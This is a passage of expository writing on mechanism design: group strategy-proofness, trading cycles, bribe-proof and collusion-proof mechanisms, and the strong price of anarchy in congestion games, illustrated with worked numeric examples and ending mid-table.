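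Pycia and Ünver's *Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources* drops the last requirement and identifies every efficient, strongly group strategy-proof rule for people who each need one object. It calls these rules *trading cycles*. The main addition is the *broker*, who controls an object and may trade it for another but cannot claim it.

Their class covers only problems where people need one object each and any object can go to anyone. Root and Ahn (2020), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*, allow any restriction on which combinations of allotments are possible. They start with two people, Jonas and Kate. An efficient rule must give both their favourites when that is possible. For each impossible pair of favourites, the rule needs a *local dictator*, who gets their favourite while the other person gets the best allotment compatible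 with it.

Two impossible pairs that share an entry must have the same dictator, or someone could gain by lying. Suppose Jonas wants a, which is incompatible with both b and c, and that he is the dictator when Kate's favourite is b but she is the dictator when it is c. If Kate likes b best and c second, she could gain by claiming to like c best. Root and Ahn prove that every rule that gives such pairs the same dictator is strategy-proof and efficient, and that no other rule for two people is both.

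How much freedom this leaves depends on which pairs are impossible:

- When Jonas and Kate each need one house, the only impossible pairs are those in which both want the same house. No two of these pairs share an entry, so the designer can choose a dictator separately for each house. Being the dictator for a house amounts to owning it.
- In a vote, both people must get the same alternative, so every pair of different favourites is impossible. With three alternatives, a chain links (a, b) to (a, c), then (b, c), (b, a), (c, a) and (c, b). Each pair shares an entry with the next, so one person must be the dictator everywhere. This is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for two voters.

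For more participants, Root and Ahn use a result that Pápai proved for houses and Samson Alva extended in 2017. A rule is strongly group strategy-proof if no individual or pair can manipulate it. With ten participants, a designer must check 45 pairs instead of 1,023 groups. For each pair, the designer holds the other eight reports fixed and checks whether the remaining two-person rule has consistent local dictators.

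Small changes to a problem can eliminate almost all the rules that are efficient and strongly group strategy-proof. For example, if people may receive two objects instead of one, and may rank bundles in any way, the only such rules are *sequential dictatorships*, in which people choose in turn and earlier choices may determine who chooses next.

The two-person case again uses a chain. Suppose one impossible pair of bundles clashes over object x and another over object y. The bundle {x, y} clashes with every bundle in both pairs, so the designer can move from the first pair to the second by changing one bundle at a time, passing only through impossible pairs. Both pairs must therefore have the same dictator.

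The same limit applies when students must share rooms in pairs. A sequential dictatorship may separate two students who rank each other first, because someone who chooses earlier may pick one of them. No efficient and strongly group strategy-proof rule can prevent this.

### How special is top trading cycles?

When people bring their own houses, a rule should also be *individually rational*, meaning that nobody ends up with a house they like less than their own. Jinpeng Ma proved in 1994 that, with strict rankings, top trading cycles is the only rule that is individually rational, efficient and strategy-proof.

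In a November 2026 paper, Doi and colleagues prove that the same rule, top trading cycles, is the only individually rational one that has no obvious group manipulations and never leaves two people who would both gain by swapping their allotments. Their definition of a group manipulation, unlike the one for voting described earlier, also counts lies that help some members and leave others indifferent. Ignoring the less obvious group lies therefore gives a designer no additional rules that meet the other two conditions.

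Protection against obvious lies by individuals is far less informative, because every individually rational rule that leaves no pair wanting to swap provides it. Whatever a person reports, the others might all insist on keeping their own houses, in which case that person keeps their own too. A person who reports honestly also has a chance of getting their favourite house, so no lie can improve either the worst or the best possible result.

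These results can fail when preferences contain ties. Suppose Jonas is indifferent between his own house and Kate's, while Kate prefers his. If the designer breaks the tie in favour of Jonas's own house, Kate cannot get the house she wants. Jonas can help her, without becoming worse off, by claiming to prefer hers. Other tie-breaking orders fail in other cases. Lars Ehlers proved in 2002 that no rule is both efficient and strongly group strategy-proof when preferences may contain any ties. *Top Trading Cycles with Indifferences under Matroid Constraints* (2026) shows that weak group strategy-proofness is still achievable. Its rule first fixes only the class of equally good objects from which each person will receive, and chooses the actual objects at the end.

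Ties in preferences are harmless if everyone has the same ones. Sandholtz and Tai (2025), in *Shapley-Scarf Markets with Objective Indifferences*, consider houses that come in types, such as dormitory rooms with the same floor plan. Everyone is indifferent between houses of the same type and strictly ranks the types. Top trading cycles with a fixed tie-breaking order is then efficient and strongly group strategy-proof again. If Jonas doesn't care which of two houses he gets, neither does Kate, so he cannot help her by swapping them.

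Real applicants may disagree about which objects are identical. Sandholtz and Tai mention a San Francisco primary school where about a quarter of the places are for teaching in Cantonese. If some families are indifferent between the two kinds of place while others strongly prefer one, the guarantees fail.

When rankings are strict, strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together ensure strong group strategy-proofness. Klaus (2026), in *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses*, shows that this no longer holds when there are ties, even if everyone agrees on which houses are tied. Suppose Jonas and Kate own identical small houses and Leo owns a large one. Jonas and Leo prefer small houses, and Kate prefers the large one. Under one of Klaus's rules, all three keep their houses if they report honestly. If Jonas claims to want the large house, he gets Kate's small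 one, Kate gets Leo's large one and Leo gets Jonas's small one, so Kate and Leo are better off and Jonas is no worse off.

Kate and Leo gain, and Jonas is just as well off. Yet the rule is non-bossy by the usual definition, because Jonas receives a different house. Klaus restores the equivalence with *welfare non-bossiness*, which requires that if a person's new report leaves them equally well off, it also leaves everyone else equally well off. The original proof then works with types in place of individual houses.

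Ma's uniqueness theorem is harder to repair. Klaus considers three owners of small houses and two owners of large ones, who each report which type they prefer, so there are 32 possible combinations of reports. Her rule gives the same outcome as top trading cycles for 31 of them. In the remaining case, everyone wants the type they don't own, so one small-house owner must go without a large house. Her rule selects a different owner for this than top trading cycles would. That owner cannot gain by claiming to prefer a small house, because they would still get a small house.

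The new rule is individually rational, efficient and strongly group strategy-proof, but no fixed tie-breaking order reproduces it. The uniqueness proofs use reports in which a person ranks a particular house first and their own second, and nobody can submit such a report if the two houses are identical. A computer search found that no smaller market with two types of house has such a counterexample.

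### The price in fairness and in lotteries

Under top trading cycles, Quinn gets Uma and Rosa gets Sara, although Quinn prefers Sara to Uma and Sara ranks Quinn above Rosa. Economists call this *justified envy*. Deferred acceptance avoids it by giving Paul and Rosa their second choices, but Quinn still gets Uma.

With priorities like Sara's and Tom's, no rule is both stable and strongly group strategy-proof. Student-proposing deferred acceptance is the only stable rule that is strategy-proof for students, and it is bossy under these priorities. Whether giving up stability is worthwhile depends on what the priorities represent. If Sara's ranking reflects a legal right to a place, Quinn has a serious complaint. If it comes from a tie-breaking lottery, the losses to Paul and Rosa are harder to justify.

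Serial dictatorship is more obviously unfair, since whoever chooses first has the greatest advantage. The usual remedy is to draw the order at random, which gives everyone the same chance of choosing first but can destroy the protection against manipulation by groups.

Suppose four people apply for two flats, A and B, and everyone prefers either flat to none. Vera and Wim prefer A, and Xenia and Yusuf prefer B. The housing office collects their rankings and then draws lots for their order. If all four report honestly, the first two in the order get the flats. If those two prefer the same flat, one of them has to take the other flat.

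| Each person's chance of getting | First choice | Second choice | No flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All report honestly | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| All accept only their first choice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

All four gain if they claim to accept only their first choices, because each trades a small chance of the worse flat for an additional chance of the better one. The lottery is therefore not even weakly group strategy-proof, although serial dictatorship is strongly group strategy-proof for every order the office might draw. In any order where the lie changes the outcome, one person loses a flat to another, but nobody knows before the draw who will lose.

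Announcing the order before people submit their rankings restores the protection but also the waste. Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proved in 2001 that, with four or more people and as many objects, no strategy-proof lottery that treats people with the same ranking alike can always avoid this waste. For some rankings, a different lottery would be at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Under their *probabilistic serial* rule, people gradually acquire shares of their favourite remaining objects, and these shares become their probabilities of receiving the objects. The rule avoids the waste but allows some people to gain by lying alone.

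## What survives when members can pay one another?

Moulin's cost-sharing mechanism prevents any lie that helps one member of a group and hurts none, but it offers much less protection once members can pay one another. *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004) gives an example in which a digital product costs 100 to make and up to 100 people can split the cost equally. One person values it at 0.99, 98 people value it at 1, and the last values it at 100. If everyone is honest, the first person refuses to pay 1, which raises the share to about 1.01. The 98 then refuse, and the last person pays the full 100 and gains nothing. If the first person instead pretends to accept 1, everyone gets the product for 1. The first person loses 0.01 and the last gains 99, so both are better off if the last pays the first any amount between 0.01 and 99.

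With side payments, only the group's total payoff matters, because winners can compensate losers. A safe mechanism must therefore ensure that no joint lie raises that total.

### No Groves mechanism is safe

The VCG mechanism is one of the *Groves mechanisms*. Suppose people report positive or negative values for a project, net of their share of its cost, and the project goes ahead if the reports add up to at least zero. If it does, each person receives the sum of everyone else's reports, or pays that amount if the sum is negative. Whether or not the project goes ahead, each person also receives or pays an amount that depends only on the others' reports. The designer can choose any such rule for setting these amounts, and one choice gives VCG.

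Green and Laffont proved in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (1979) that when members can pay one another, for any group size above one, every Groves mechanism lets some group of exactly that size profit by lying together. Groves mechanisms are the only strategy-proof ones that always make the efficient decision in this setting, so a designer who wants to protect against such groups must give up efficiency.

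Four pairs of reports are enough to show this for two people. Suppose Dora and Emil can each value the project at 1 or −2, and everyone else's reports add up to zero. The project then goes ahead only if both report 1.

1. The project fails if either or both report −2. The pair must receive the same total, T, in all three of these cases. Otherwise they would always report whichever case paid them most.
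2. If Emil reports −2 and Dora switches from −2 to 1, only Emil's extra amount can change. The total stays at T, so his amount does not change either. By the same argument, Dora's extra amount does not depend on Emil's report.
3. If both report 1, their extra amounts therefore still add up to T. The project now goes ahead, so each also receives the other's reported value of 1, and the pair receives T + 2.
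4. Suppose the true values are 1 and −2. Honesty gives the pair T. If both report 1, the project costs them 1 in total but they receive 2 more, so they come out 1 ahead.

A Groves mechanism pays each person an amount equal to the others' benefit so that each person takes it into account. Two people who act together already care about each other's benefit, so the payment makes them count it twice.

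If the groups are fixed and known, the designer can avoid this problem by treating each group as one participant. Hagen points to later work in which the designer does not know the groups but each person belongs to only one. The designer can then adapt VCG by asking people to report their group as well as their preferences.

Green and Laffont found that small groups matter less in large populations. Under VCG, the best lie is roughly for every member to report the group's total value. Two people who value the project at 1 and 3 would both report 4. This helps only if the outsiders' reports nearly cancel out, which becomes less likely as the population grows. If values follow a normal distribution around zero, the chance that any group smaller than the sixth root of the population can gain more than a given amount per member tends to zero. For a million people, the sixth root is 10. Green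 and Laffont expected larger groups to have trouble keeping their members in line and avoiding infiltrators.

### One bribe is enough

Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, asked what a designer can achieve by giving up efficiency and guarding against only the simplest deal, in which one person reports honestly and pays another to misreport. A rule is *bribe-proof* if it is strategy-proof and no such deal leaves both people better off. The definition assumes that the two people trust each other, which Schummer treats as the designer's worst case.

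A few useful rules pass this test. In the bus-stop vote, the favourite spots are 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90, and the median rule selects 40. Suppose each neighbour loses 1 for every house number between their favourite spot and the stop. If the neighbour at 40 reported 50 instead, the neighbour at 70 would gain 10 but the neighbour at 40 would lose 10, so no bribe can make both better off.

This protection fails if neighbours can pool their money. Those at 70 and 90 would gain 20 between them from the same lie, so they could pay 15 for it. It also fails against a single briber if the stop can go only at 30 or 52 and the neighbours decide by majority vote. The neighbour at 40 prefers 30 but would lose only 2 by voting for 52, while the neighbour at 70 would gain 22.

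Bribe-proofness is demanding because a person who is almost indifferent between two outcomes will switch for a tiny bribe, even if somebody else cares a great deal about the choice. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and one person's preferences change gradually. Wherever the rule switches from one outcome to another, this person must be indifferent between the two results, including payments, or they could gain by lying near that point. Anyone else who preferred one result could buy it for almost nothing, so everyone else must be indifferent too. Between these points, the outcome and the person's own payment stay the same, so they could change other people's payments at no cost to themselves. Those payments must therefore also stay the same.

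Schummer's theorems make this precise for people whose payoff is their value for the outcome plus any money they receive. The values must vary continuously with people's types, and the set of outcomes must be compact (closed and bounded), which is always true of a finite set. Under a bribe-proof rule, no one's report can affect anyone else's payoff if either of these conditions holds:

- There are finitely many outcomes and the domain is *connected*, meaning that each person's type can change continuously from any possible type to any other.
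- The domain is *smoothly connected*, meaning that between any two of a person's types there is a path along which the value of every outcome changes smoothly and at a bounded rate.

The rule must ignore all reports if the domain is also *monotonically closed*. A domain is monotonically closed if, for any type and any outcome, the person could have another type under which they value that outcome more highly relative to every other outcome.

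The median rule is an exception when the stop can go anywhere, because there are infinitely many outcomes and the domain is not smoothly connected. A neighbour's loss falls steadily as the stop approaches their favourite spot, then suddenly starts to rise once the stop passes it. If losses were instead very small near that spot, the others could pay the neighbour very little to accept a small move.

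Another of Schummer's examples shows why the last condition matters. Two people work in neighbouring offices. The first has a noisy air conditioner that costs the second 1 whenever it is on, and the second has a quiet one. Each decides whether to use their own, and the first pays the second 1 whenever the noisy one is on. The decisions respond to what both people want, but neither person's report affects the other's payoff, so neither has a reason to pay the other to misreport.

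The theorems also do not rule out rules on domains with gaps, where no one ever has to be almost indifferent. Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer (2015) construct some of the few known non-trivial examples in *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains*.

*Collusion-proof and Fair Auctions* (Hagen, 2019) studies strongly group strategy-proof auctions of a single item without side payments. The auctions must be symmetric, so that bidders with equal values get equal payoffs, and non-trivial, so that at least one bidder's payoff sometimes changes. Such auctions exist if and only if the set of possible values has a gap just below its highest value. They therefore exist when the set is finite, but not when it is an interval.

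Suppose three bidders each value a painting at a whole number from 1 to 10. The seller keeps the painting unless somebody reports 10. In that case, one of the bidders who reported 10 buys it for 9.9 and the other two receive 0.1 each, so all three gain 0.1 if the buyer really values it at 10. If nobody does, a bidder who wins by claiming to loses at least 0.9 while the other two gain only 0.2 in total, so even side payments cannot make the lie profitable for the group. If the price were 9.5 and the other two received 0.5 each, side payments could make it profitable, because a buyer with a value of 9 would lose 0.5 and the other two would gain 1 in total. Hagen's condition allows both prices because it does not take side payments into account.

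### Posted prices

A buyer of a digital film does not care whether somebody else also buys a copy, so the domain is not monotonically closed and the outcome can depend on what people report. The seller can set a price for each person in advance and let them accept or refuse. Nobody's answer affects anyone else's terms, so a group's total payoff is highest when each member makes the choice that is best for them individually, and side payments give members no reason to choose differently.

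Goldberg and Hartline studied settings where each person either gets what they want or does not, and has one private value for it. They proved that if no pair can raise its total payoff by lying, the mechanism must use posted prices, and no larger group can gain by lying either. The theorem also covers mechanisms that use chance. If no pair can gain by lying in such a mechanism, nobody's bid can affect anyone else's chance of winning or expected payment.

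To see why, suppose Ann's true value is v and she bids a higher amount b. Let x(v) and x(b) be her chances of winning with these bids. In a strategy-proof mechanism, the lie costs her at most

(b − v) × (x(b) − x(v)).

Ben cannot gain more than this, or he could pay Ann to lie. Divide the increase from v to b into k equal steps. The same limit applies to each step, since Ann's true value might have been the bid at which that step begins. Each step is (b − v)/k long, and the increases in her chance of winning add up to x(b) − x(v), so Ben's total gain is at most 1/k of the original limit. Since k can be as large as we like, he gains nothing. The same argument in the other direction shows that he loses nothing either.

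If members can pay one another, neither a buyer's price nor her chance to buy can depend on other people's answers. Suppose a seller offers a painting to Ann for 5 and, if she refuses, to Ben for the same price. Goldberg and Hartline show that offers made in a fixed order resist manipulation by groups whose members cannot pay one another. But if side payments are possible and the painting is worth 6 to Ann and 10 to Ben, he can pay her 2 to refuse, and both gain.

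This makes it hard to sell scarce items efficiently. Suppose a mechanism for selling one painting to 11 bidders guaranteed at least a tenth of the highest possible total value. If one bidder values the painting at 1 and the rest value it at 0, that bidder must win with probability at least 1/10. This probability cannot depend on the others' bids, so if all 11 value the painting at 1, each must still win with probability at least 1/10. The seller would then have to sell at least 1.1 paintings on average. The same argument rules out any other fixed percentage.

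The seller loses revenue even with unlimited copies to sell. If buyers' values can lie anywhere between 1 and 1,000, no posted-price mechanism can guarantee more than about a seventh of what the best single price would earn. A seller who knows roughly what buyers will pay can do much better, but cannot learn this from those buyers' own bids.

Goldberg and Hartline recover much of this loss by requiring only that lies be unprofitable *with high probability*. In their auction for digital goods, the seller counts how many bids reach each price and rounds each count down to a point on a randomly shifted scale. The seller then charges the price that would bring in the most revenue based on the rounded counts.

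A small group can rarely change the rounded counts. If 1,000 people bid at least a certain price, five conspirators can change that count only to between 995 and 1,005. If neighbouring points on the scale differ by a factor of two, the chance that a point falls in this range is about 1.4%. The seller has to consider several prices, but can keep the total risk low by allowing only prices with many buyers. The auction earns at least a fixed fraction of what the best single price would. For k identical items, a related auction achieves at least 1/32 of the highest possible total value on average, and the chance that a group of t people has a profitable lie is of order t/k. These guarantees limit the chance that a lie is profitable but not the size of the profit, so a large enough prize might still make the gamble worthwhile.

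If members can exchange goods as well as money, everyone must face the same price. Hagen's 2023 paper on procurement proves that only *fixed-price mechanisms* then remain. The buyer offers every supplier the same price per unit, possibly with lump-sum payments, and each supplier chooses how much to deliver. Suppose the buyer instead paid one supplier 12 for a further unit and another only 8. If the second supplier could make that unit for 9, the first could buy it for 10 and deliver it as their own, and both would profit.

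Without side payments, the buyer has more freedom in setting prices. With two suppliers, for example, the buyer might pay 10 per unit if both are willing to supply at that price, and 6 if only one is. Suppose each can make one unit, at a cost of 11 for the first supplier and 5 for the second. If the first pretended to be willing, it would lose 1 and raise the second's profit by 4. It wouldn't do this for nothing, but the second could pay it 2 to do so. Hagen finds that, even without side payments, this freedom doesn't benefit the buyer on average if the suppliers' costs are independent draws from the same distribution, and the best scheme of this kind then uses a single price.

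### Conspirators who do not know each other's values

Arranging a bribe is harder when people don't know one another's values. In the project example, suppose Emil promises to pay Dora to report 1 if her true value is −2. If her true value is 1, she can claim that it is −2, take the money and report 1 as she would have done anyway.

Jacques Crémer's *Manipulations by coalitions under asymmetric information* (1996) examines Groves mechanisms with two possible outcomes when the conspirators face this problem. To work together, they need a private mechanism that sets what each member reports and what members pay one another, and it must itself be strategy-proof. According to Schummer, Crémer found that some Groves mechanisms are then safe against all pairs. None is safe against all groups of three, but whenever three members manipulate the mechanism, two of them can manipulate the group's plan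 at the third's expense.

But private information does not protect every mechanism. The bidding ring described by Graham and Marshall overcomes it by holding an auction among its members. Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, give a similar example with two suppliers whose costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer who needs one item runs a second-price auction, in which the lower bidder wins and receives the higher bid. Without collusion, the buyer pays 2/3 on average. But the suppliers can first hold a private auction to decide who will win. The loser then bids 1 in the official auction, so the buyer always pays 1.

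A designer who expects collusion can choose a mechanism that makes it harder. Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, developed a model of collusion in which an outsider who does not know the members' types proposes a *side contract*. The members report their types to the outsider, who tells them what to report to the designer and how much to pay one another. The payments must add up to zero, and the contract must give members a reason to join and to report their types honestly.

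In Laffont and Martimort's model with two people and independent types, collusion need not leave the designer worse off, provided the mechanism can treat the two people differently. Their later paper, *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000), considers a public good for two people whose types are positively correlated. Without collusion, even a slight correlation helps the designer greatly, because each person's report is evidence about the other's type. The designer can make each person's payment depend on the other's report and reach the fully efficient result at no extra cost. Colluders can undermine this by coordinating their reports, and to prevent that the designer generally has to provide an inefficient amount of the good.

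The loss becomes small again when the correlation is almost perfect. Laffont and Martimort explain that the designer can then refuse to provide the good whenever the two reports differ. This stops the collusion, and little is lost because the two people rarely have different types.

### Selling the project to the group

Che and Kim found a more general solution, which they describe as selling the firm to the coalition. In the two-supplier example, the buyer pays a fixed 2/3 to the *higher* bidder, who must pay the lower bidder the amount of the lower bid to make the item. If the suppliers act separately, a supplier with cost c bids 1/2 + c/3. With costs of 0.3 and 0.9, the bids are 0.6 and 0.8. The first supplier makes the item for 0.6 and earns 0.3, while the second keeps the remaining 0.07 of the buyer's payment.

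The buyer now pays 2/3 whatever the suppliers bid. Together the suppliers keep 2/3 minus the cost of production, and the auction already gives the job to the cheaper supplier, so they gain nothing by colluding. On average, each supplier earns as much as in the second-price auction without collusion, so both are willing to take part.

The device also works when the designer wants an inefficient outcome. Suppose a seller faces two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller does best by refusing bids below 1/2, which earns 5/12 on average but sometimes leaves the item unsold. If the seller instead always demands a total of 5/12 from the bidders, they would prefer to give the item to whoever values it most every time. The item would then be worth 2/3 on average to its recipient, leaving the bidders 2/3 − 5/12 = 1/4 after payment. But under this efficient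 rule, the bidders must together earn at least 1/3 on average to have a reason to report their values honestly to each other, so they cannot make the change.

With independent types, Che and Kim prove that the designer can achieve any average payoff that is possible without collusion. The designer need not know how the group divides its gains or whether its members can exchange goods afterwards. With correlated types, the result holds for almost every distribution if there are at least three people and finitely many types, though with exactly three people, at least one must have more than two possible types. The result generally fails with two people, in line with Laffont and Martimort's result. *Collusion-Proof Mechanism Design in Two-Agent Nonlinear Pricing Environments* (Meng and Tian, 2014) also finds that preventing collusion between two customers with correlated types is costly.

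If only some participants collude, they may try to profit at the expense of the others as well as the designer. Che and Kim's solution for independent types requires the designer to identify two members of the colluding group, who bear the risk of changes in the payments to everyone else. The outsiders must also be willing to take part and report honestly even if they know everybody's type.

### What does the designer need to protect?

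Che and Kim's result does not contradict the impossibility theorems. Schummer, and Goldberg and Hartline, require that no group can profit by lying together, while Che and Kim allow collusion as long as it does not reduce the designer's payoff. In their procurement example, the buyer still pays 2/3 if the suppliers sign up and then tell each other their costs. In the sale example, bidders who learned each other's values could always give the item to whoever valued it most, but the seller would still receive 5/12. This is enough for a seller who cares only about revenue, but not for a public body that also cares who receives the item.

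The device also requires the designer to know how likely different types are, and the participants to share this knowledge. Participants must be able and willing to bear losses. If the two suppliers have costs of 0.9 and 0.96, they receive 2/3 for an item that costs at least 0.9 to make, so together they lose at least 0.23. Suppliers who dislike risk would demand extra payment for taking part, and those without enough cash could not take part.

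Timing also matters, because Che and Kim assume that people decide whether to take part before they can collude. If the two suppliers could compare costs first, they would refuse to take part whenever both had costs above 2/3, leaving the buyer with nothing in one case out of nine. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* studies bidders who can also collude on whether to take part. In some settings, the seller can still earn as much as without collusion by exploiting what the bidders do not know about each other, but in others the seller earns less.

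A posted price avoids the timing problem but costs the buyer more. To be certain of getting the item, the buyer would have to offer one chosen supplier a price of 1, the highest possible cost. That is 1/3 more than the buyer pays under Che and Kim's mechanism, but the chosen supplier will accept the offer regardless of how much the two suppliers know about each other or when they talk.

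## How much is lost or gained when players in a congestion game can coordinate?

In a *congestion game*, nobody reports anything to a mechanism. Each player chooses resources, such as roads, computers or cables, and the cost of using a resource depends on how many players choose it. Players who coordinate may avoid a jam that hurts everyone, or they may push it onto somebody else. Three ratios measure these effects:

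| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| *Price of anarchy* | cost of the worst Nash equilibrium ÷ lowest possible cost |
| *Strong price of anarchy* | cost of the worst strong Nash equilibrium ÷ lowest possible cost |
| *Price of collusion* | cost of the worst equilibrium when fixed coalitions each minimise their members' joint cost ÷ cost of the worst equilibrium without coalitions |

Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the price of anarchy in 1999, and *Strong price of anarchy* (Andelman, Feldman and Mansour, 2009) adapted it to groups by considering only strong Nash equilibria, which no group can leave to the benefit of all its members. Every strong Nash equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so the strong price of anarchy never exceeds the ordinary one. If it is much lower, most of the loss comes from a failure to coordinate, but if the two are close, the loss comes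 from the players' selfishness and talking to one another will not help much.

The price of collusion can be above or below 1. A coalition that minimizes its joint cost may have some members accept higher individual costs, so the outcome may not be an equilibrium of the original game.

### Two jobs on the wrong machines

Two people share two computers. One has a video to process and the other has a database to search.

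| | Graphics machine | Memory machine |
|---|---|---|
| Video job | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| Database job | 100 minutes | 1 minute |

Each person waits until everything on their machine has finished, and the social cost is the longer of the two waits. Suppose the video job is on the memory machine and the database job is on the graphics machine. Both people wait 100 minutes. If the owner of the video job moved it to the graphics machine, they would wait 100 + 1 = 101 minutes, so they leave it where it is. The same reasoning applies to the other owner, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Its social cost is 100 times the minimum.

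If the owners swap machines together, each waits one minute. The swap leads to the only strong equilibrium, so the strong price of anarchy in this game is 1. Replacing the 100 with a larger number can make the ordinary price of anarchy arbitrarily high.

Andelman and colleagues use an example of this kind to introduce scheduling on *unrelated* machines, where a job that is fast on one machine may be slow on another. They prove that these games always have a strong equilibrium. They list each assignment's machine loads from highest to lowest and choose the assignment with the smallest highest load, breaking ties by the second-highest load, and so on. If some group of jobs could still gain by moving, then in the smallest such group, every machine that a member leaves must receive another member, and every machine that receives a member must lose one, since otherwise a single job or a smaller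 group could already gain. Only these machines' loads change, and each new load is lower than the load that an arriving member had before, so the highest load among them falls. The new list would then be better than the chosen one, which is impossible, so the chosen assignment is a strong equilibrium. Since it also has the lowest possible maximum load, the best strong equilibrium is always optimal.

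The proof requires every member of the group to gain. With three equal jobs on two identical machines, two jobs must share a machine. If one of them moves to the other machine, its own load stays at 2, but the load of the job it leaves falls from 2 to 1. No assignment of these jobs is therefore stable against groups that can include members who neither gain nor lose.

### How bad can a strong equilibrium be?

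Andelman and colleagues showed that the worst strong price of anarchy for m unrelated machines is between m and 2m − 1. Fiat, Kaplan and colleagues (2007), in *Strong Price of Anarchy for Machine Load Balancing*, proved that it is exactly m. The maximum load in a strong equilibrium is therefore at most m times the lowest possible maximum load.

1. The least loaded machine has a load of at most OPT. Otherwise all jobs would gain by moving to the optimal assignment together.
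2. Each machine's load exceeds the next one's by at most OPT. Suppose machine i's load were more than OPT above that of machine i + 1. All the jobs on machines 1 to i could then move to their places in the optimal assignment. A job that landed on one of these machines would find a load of at most OPT, and a job that landed elsewhere would find at most OPT more than the load of machine i + 1. All of them would gain.
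3. Adding up the m − 1 steps and the load of the last machine gives at most m × OPT for the most loaded machine.

A loss of this size can occur because one satisfied player may block everybody else. Suppose job 1 takes 1 minute on machine 1 or 3, job 2 takes 2 minutes on machine 2 and 1 on machine 1, and job 3 takes 3 minutes on machine 3 and 1 on machine 2. If each job is on the machine with its own number, the longest wait is 3 minutes, although a different assignment would finish every job in 1. Job 1 cannot finish in less than 1 minute, so its owner won't join any group. With job 1 still on machine 1, job 2 would wait 2 minutes there, as it does now, so its owner has no reason to move it. With job 2 still on machine 2, job 3 would likewise wait 3 minutes there, so its owner has no reason to move it either.

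Small groups may achieve little. When each of m jobs is on the wrong machine and all must move at once, a group of m − 1 cannot break the equilibrium, so the loss can again be arbitrarily large. For groups of up to k members, with k at least m, Fiat and colleagues prove that the worst ratio for n jobs lies between

(m − 1)(n − m + 1)/(k − m + 1) and 2m(n − m + 1)/(k − m + 2).

With 10 machines, 1,000 jobs and groups of up to 100, this is between about 98 and 215. If groups can be any size, it is 10.

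Coordination matters less when the machines are more alike. If they differ only in speed, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to log m/log log m, and Fiat and colleagues prove that the strong price of anarchy grows in proportion to log m/(log log m)². *Selfish Jobs with Favorite Machines* (2017) examines a setting between this one and unrelated machines. In that setting, the strong price of anarchy is below 2, the value for two unrelated machines.

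With identical machines, coordination does not improve the worst case. Suppose two jobs of size 2 share one machine and two jobs of size 1 share the other. The maximum load is 4, but putting one large and one small job on each machine would reduce it to 3. The owners of the small jobs already have a load of 2 and would refuse to swap, so the original assignment is a strong equilibrium. Andelman and colleagues extend the example to m machines, where the ratio of the equilibrium's maximum load to the optimal one is 2/(1 + 1/m). This ratio approaches 2 as m grows, and the ordinary price of anarchy is at most 2.

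### Sharing the cost of a network

Coordination helps much more when players share a fixed cost. In *Strong Equilibrium in Cost Sharing Connection Games*, Epstein, Feldman and Mansour (2007) study games in which each player must connect two points in a network and the users of a link split its cost equally. Players choose only their routes, unlike in the cost-sharing mechanisms discussed earlier, where they bid and may go without the service.

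Suppose 100 players can use either of two cables, which cost 100 and 1. If all of them use the expensive cable, each pays 1. Anyone who moved to the cheap cable alone would also pay 1, so nobody has a reason to move. If all moved together, each would pay 0.01. In general, the price of anarchy for n players can be as high as n.

Epstein and colleagues prove that the strong price of anarchy is at most Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 1,000 players, coordination reduces the worst case from 1,000 times the optimum to about 7.5 times.

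To see why, suppose all n players in a strong equilibrium moved to their routes in the cheapest network. At least one would not gain, so that player already pays no more than their share in that network. We set this player aside and repeat the argument with the remaining n − 1, continuing until no players remain. Players who have been set aside keep their equilibrium routes, which can only reduce the movers' shares. Each player therefore pays at most what their share would be if only the players then remaining, including them, used the cheapest network. If j players use a link of cost c in that network, their shares of it are c/j, c/(j − 1) and so on up to c, in the order they are set aside. These add up to Hⱼ × c. Since Hⱼ is at most Hₙ, the sum over all links is at most Hₙ times the optimum.

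With n players and groups of at most k members, the worst case is between n/k and (n/k) × Hₖ times the optimum, where Hₖ is the kth harmonic number. For 1,000 players and groups of up to ten, that is between 100 and 293 times.

Players do better still if they can divide each link's cost as they like. Epstein and colleagues proved that every strong equilibrium then has the lowest possible cost when all players connect to the same source. The journal version, *Strong equilibrium in cost sharing connection games*, removes the restriction to one source.

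Andelman and colleagues also consider players who build the network themselves. Each player can buy links to others at a price of α per link, and everyone can use every link. A player's cost is the price of the links they buy plus their total distance to all other players, counted in links. If α is at least 2, the network with the lowest total cost is a star, in which everyone connects to one central player. This star is a strong equilibrium if each of the other players buys their own link to the center.

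Other strong equilibria cost at most twice as much as the star, whereas the known lower bound on the ordinary price of anarchy is 3. If every player who buys links had a total distance above 3n − 5, these buyers could all gain by rebuilding the network as a tree. Each would link to the same central player and use any remaining links to connect the players who buy none. No buyer would need more links than before, and each would be 1 step from the centre, 2 from the other buyers and at most 3 from everyone else, for a total of at most 3n − 5. A strong equilibrium must therefore contain at least one buyer whose total distance is already this low. Any Nash equilibrium with such a player costs at most 2(n − 1)(α + 2n − 3), which is less than twice the star's cost of (n − 1)(α + 2n − 2).

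### Drivers who could all take a shorter route

The cost of using a road usually rises with the number of drivers on it. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, prove that the price of anarchy is 5/2 when this rise is linear and the social cost is the average cost per player. Three drivers and six stretches of road are enough to reach 5/2, with each driver's cost on a stretch equal to the number of drivers there.

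| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| Driver 2 | A2, B2 | A1, A3, B3 |
| Driver 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

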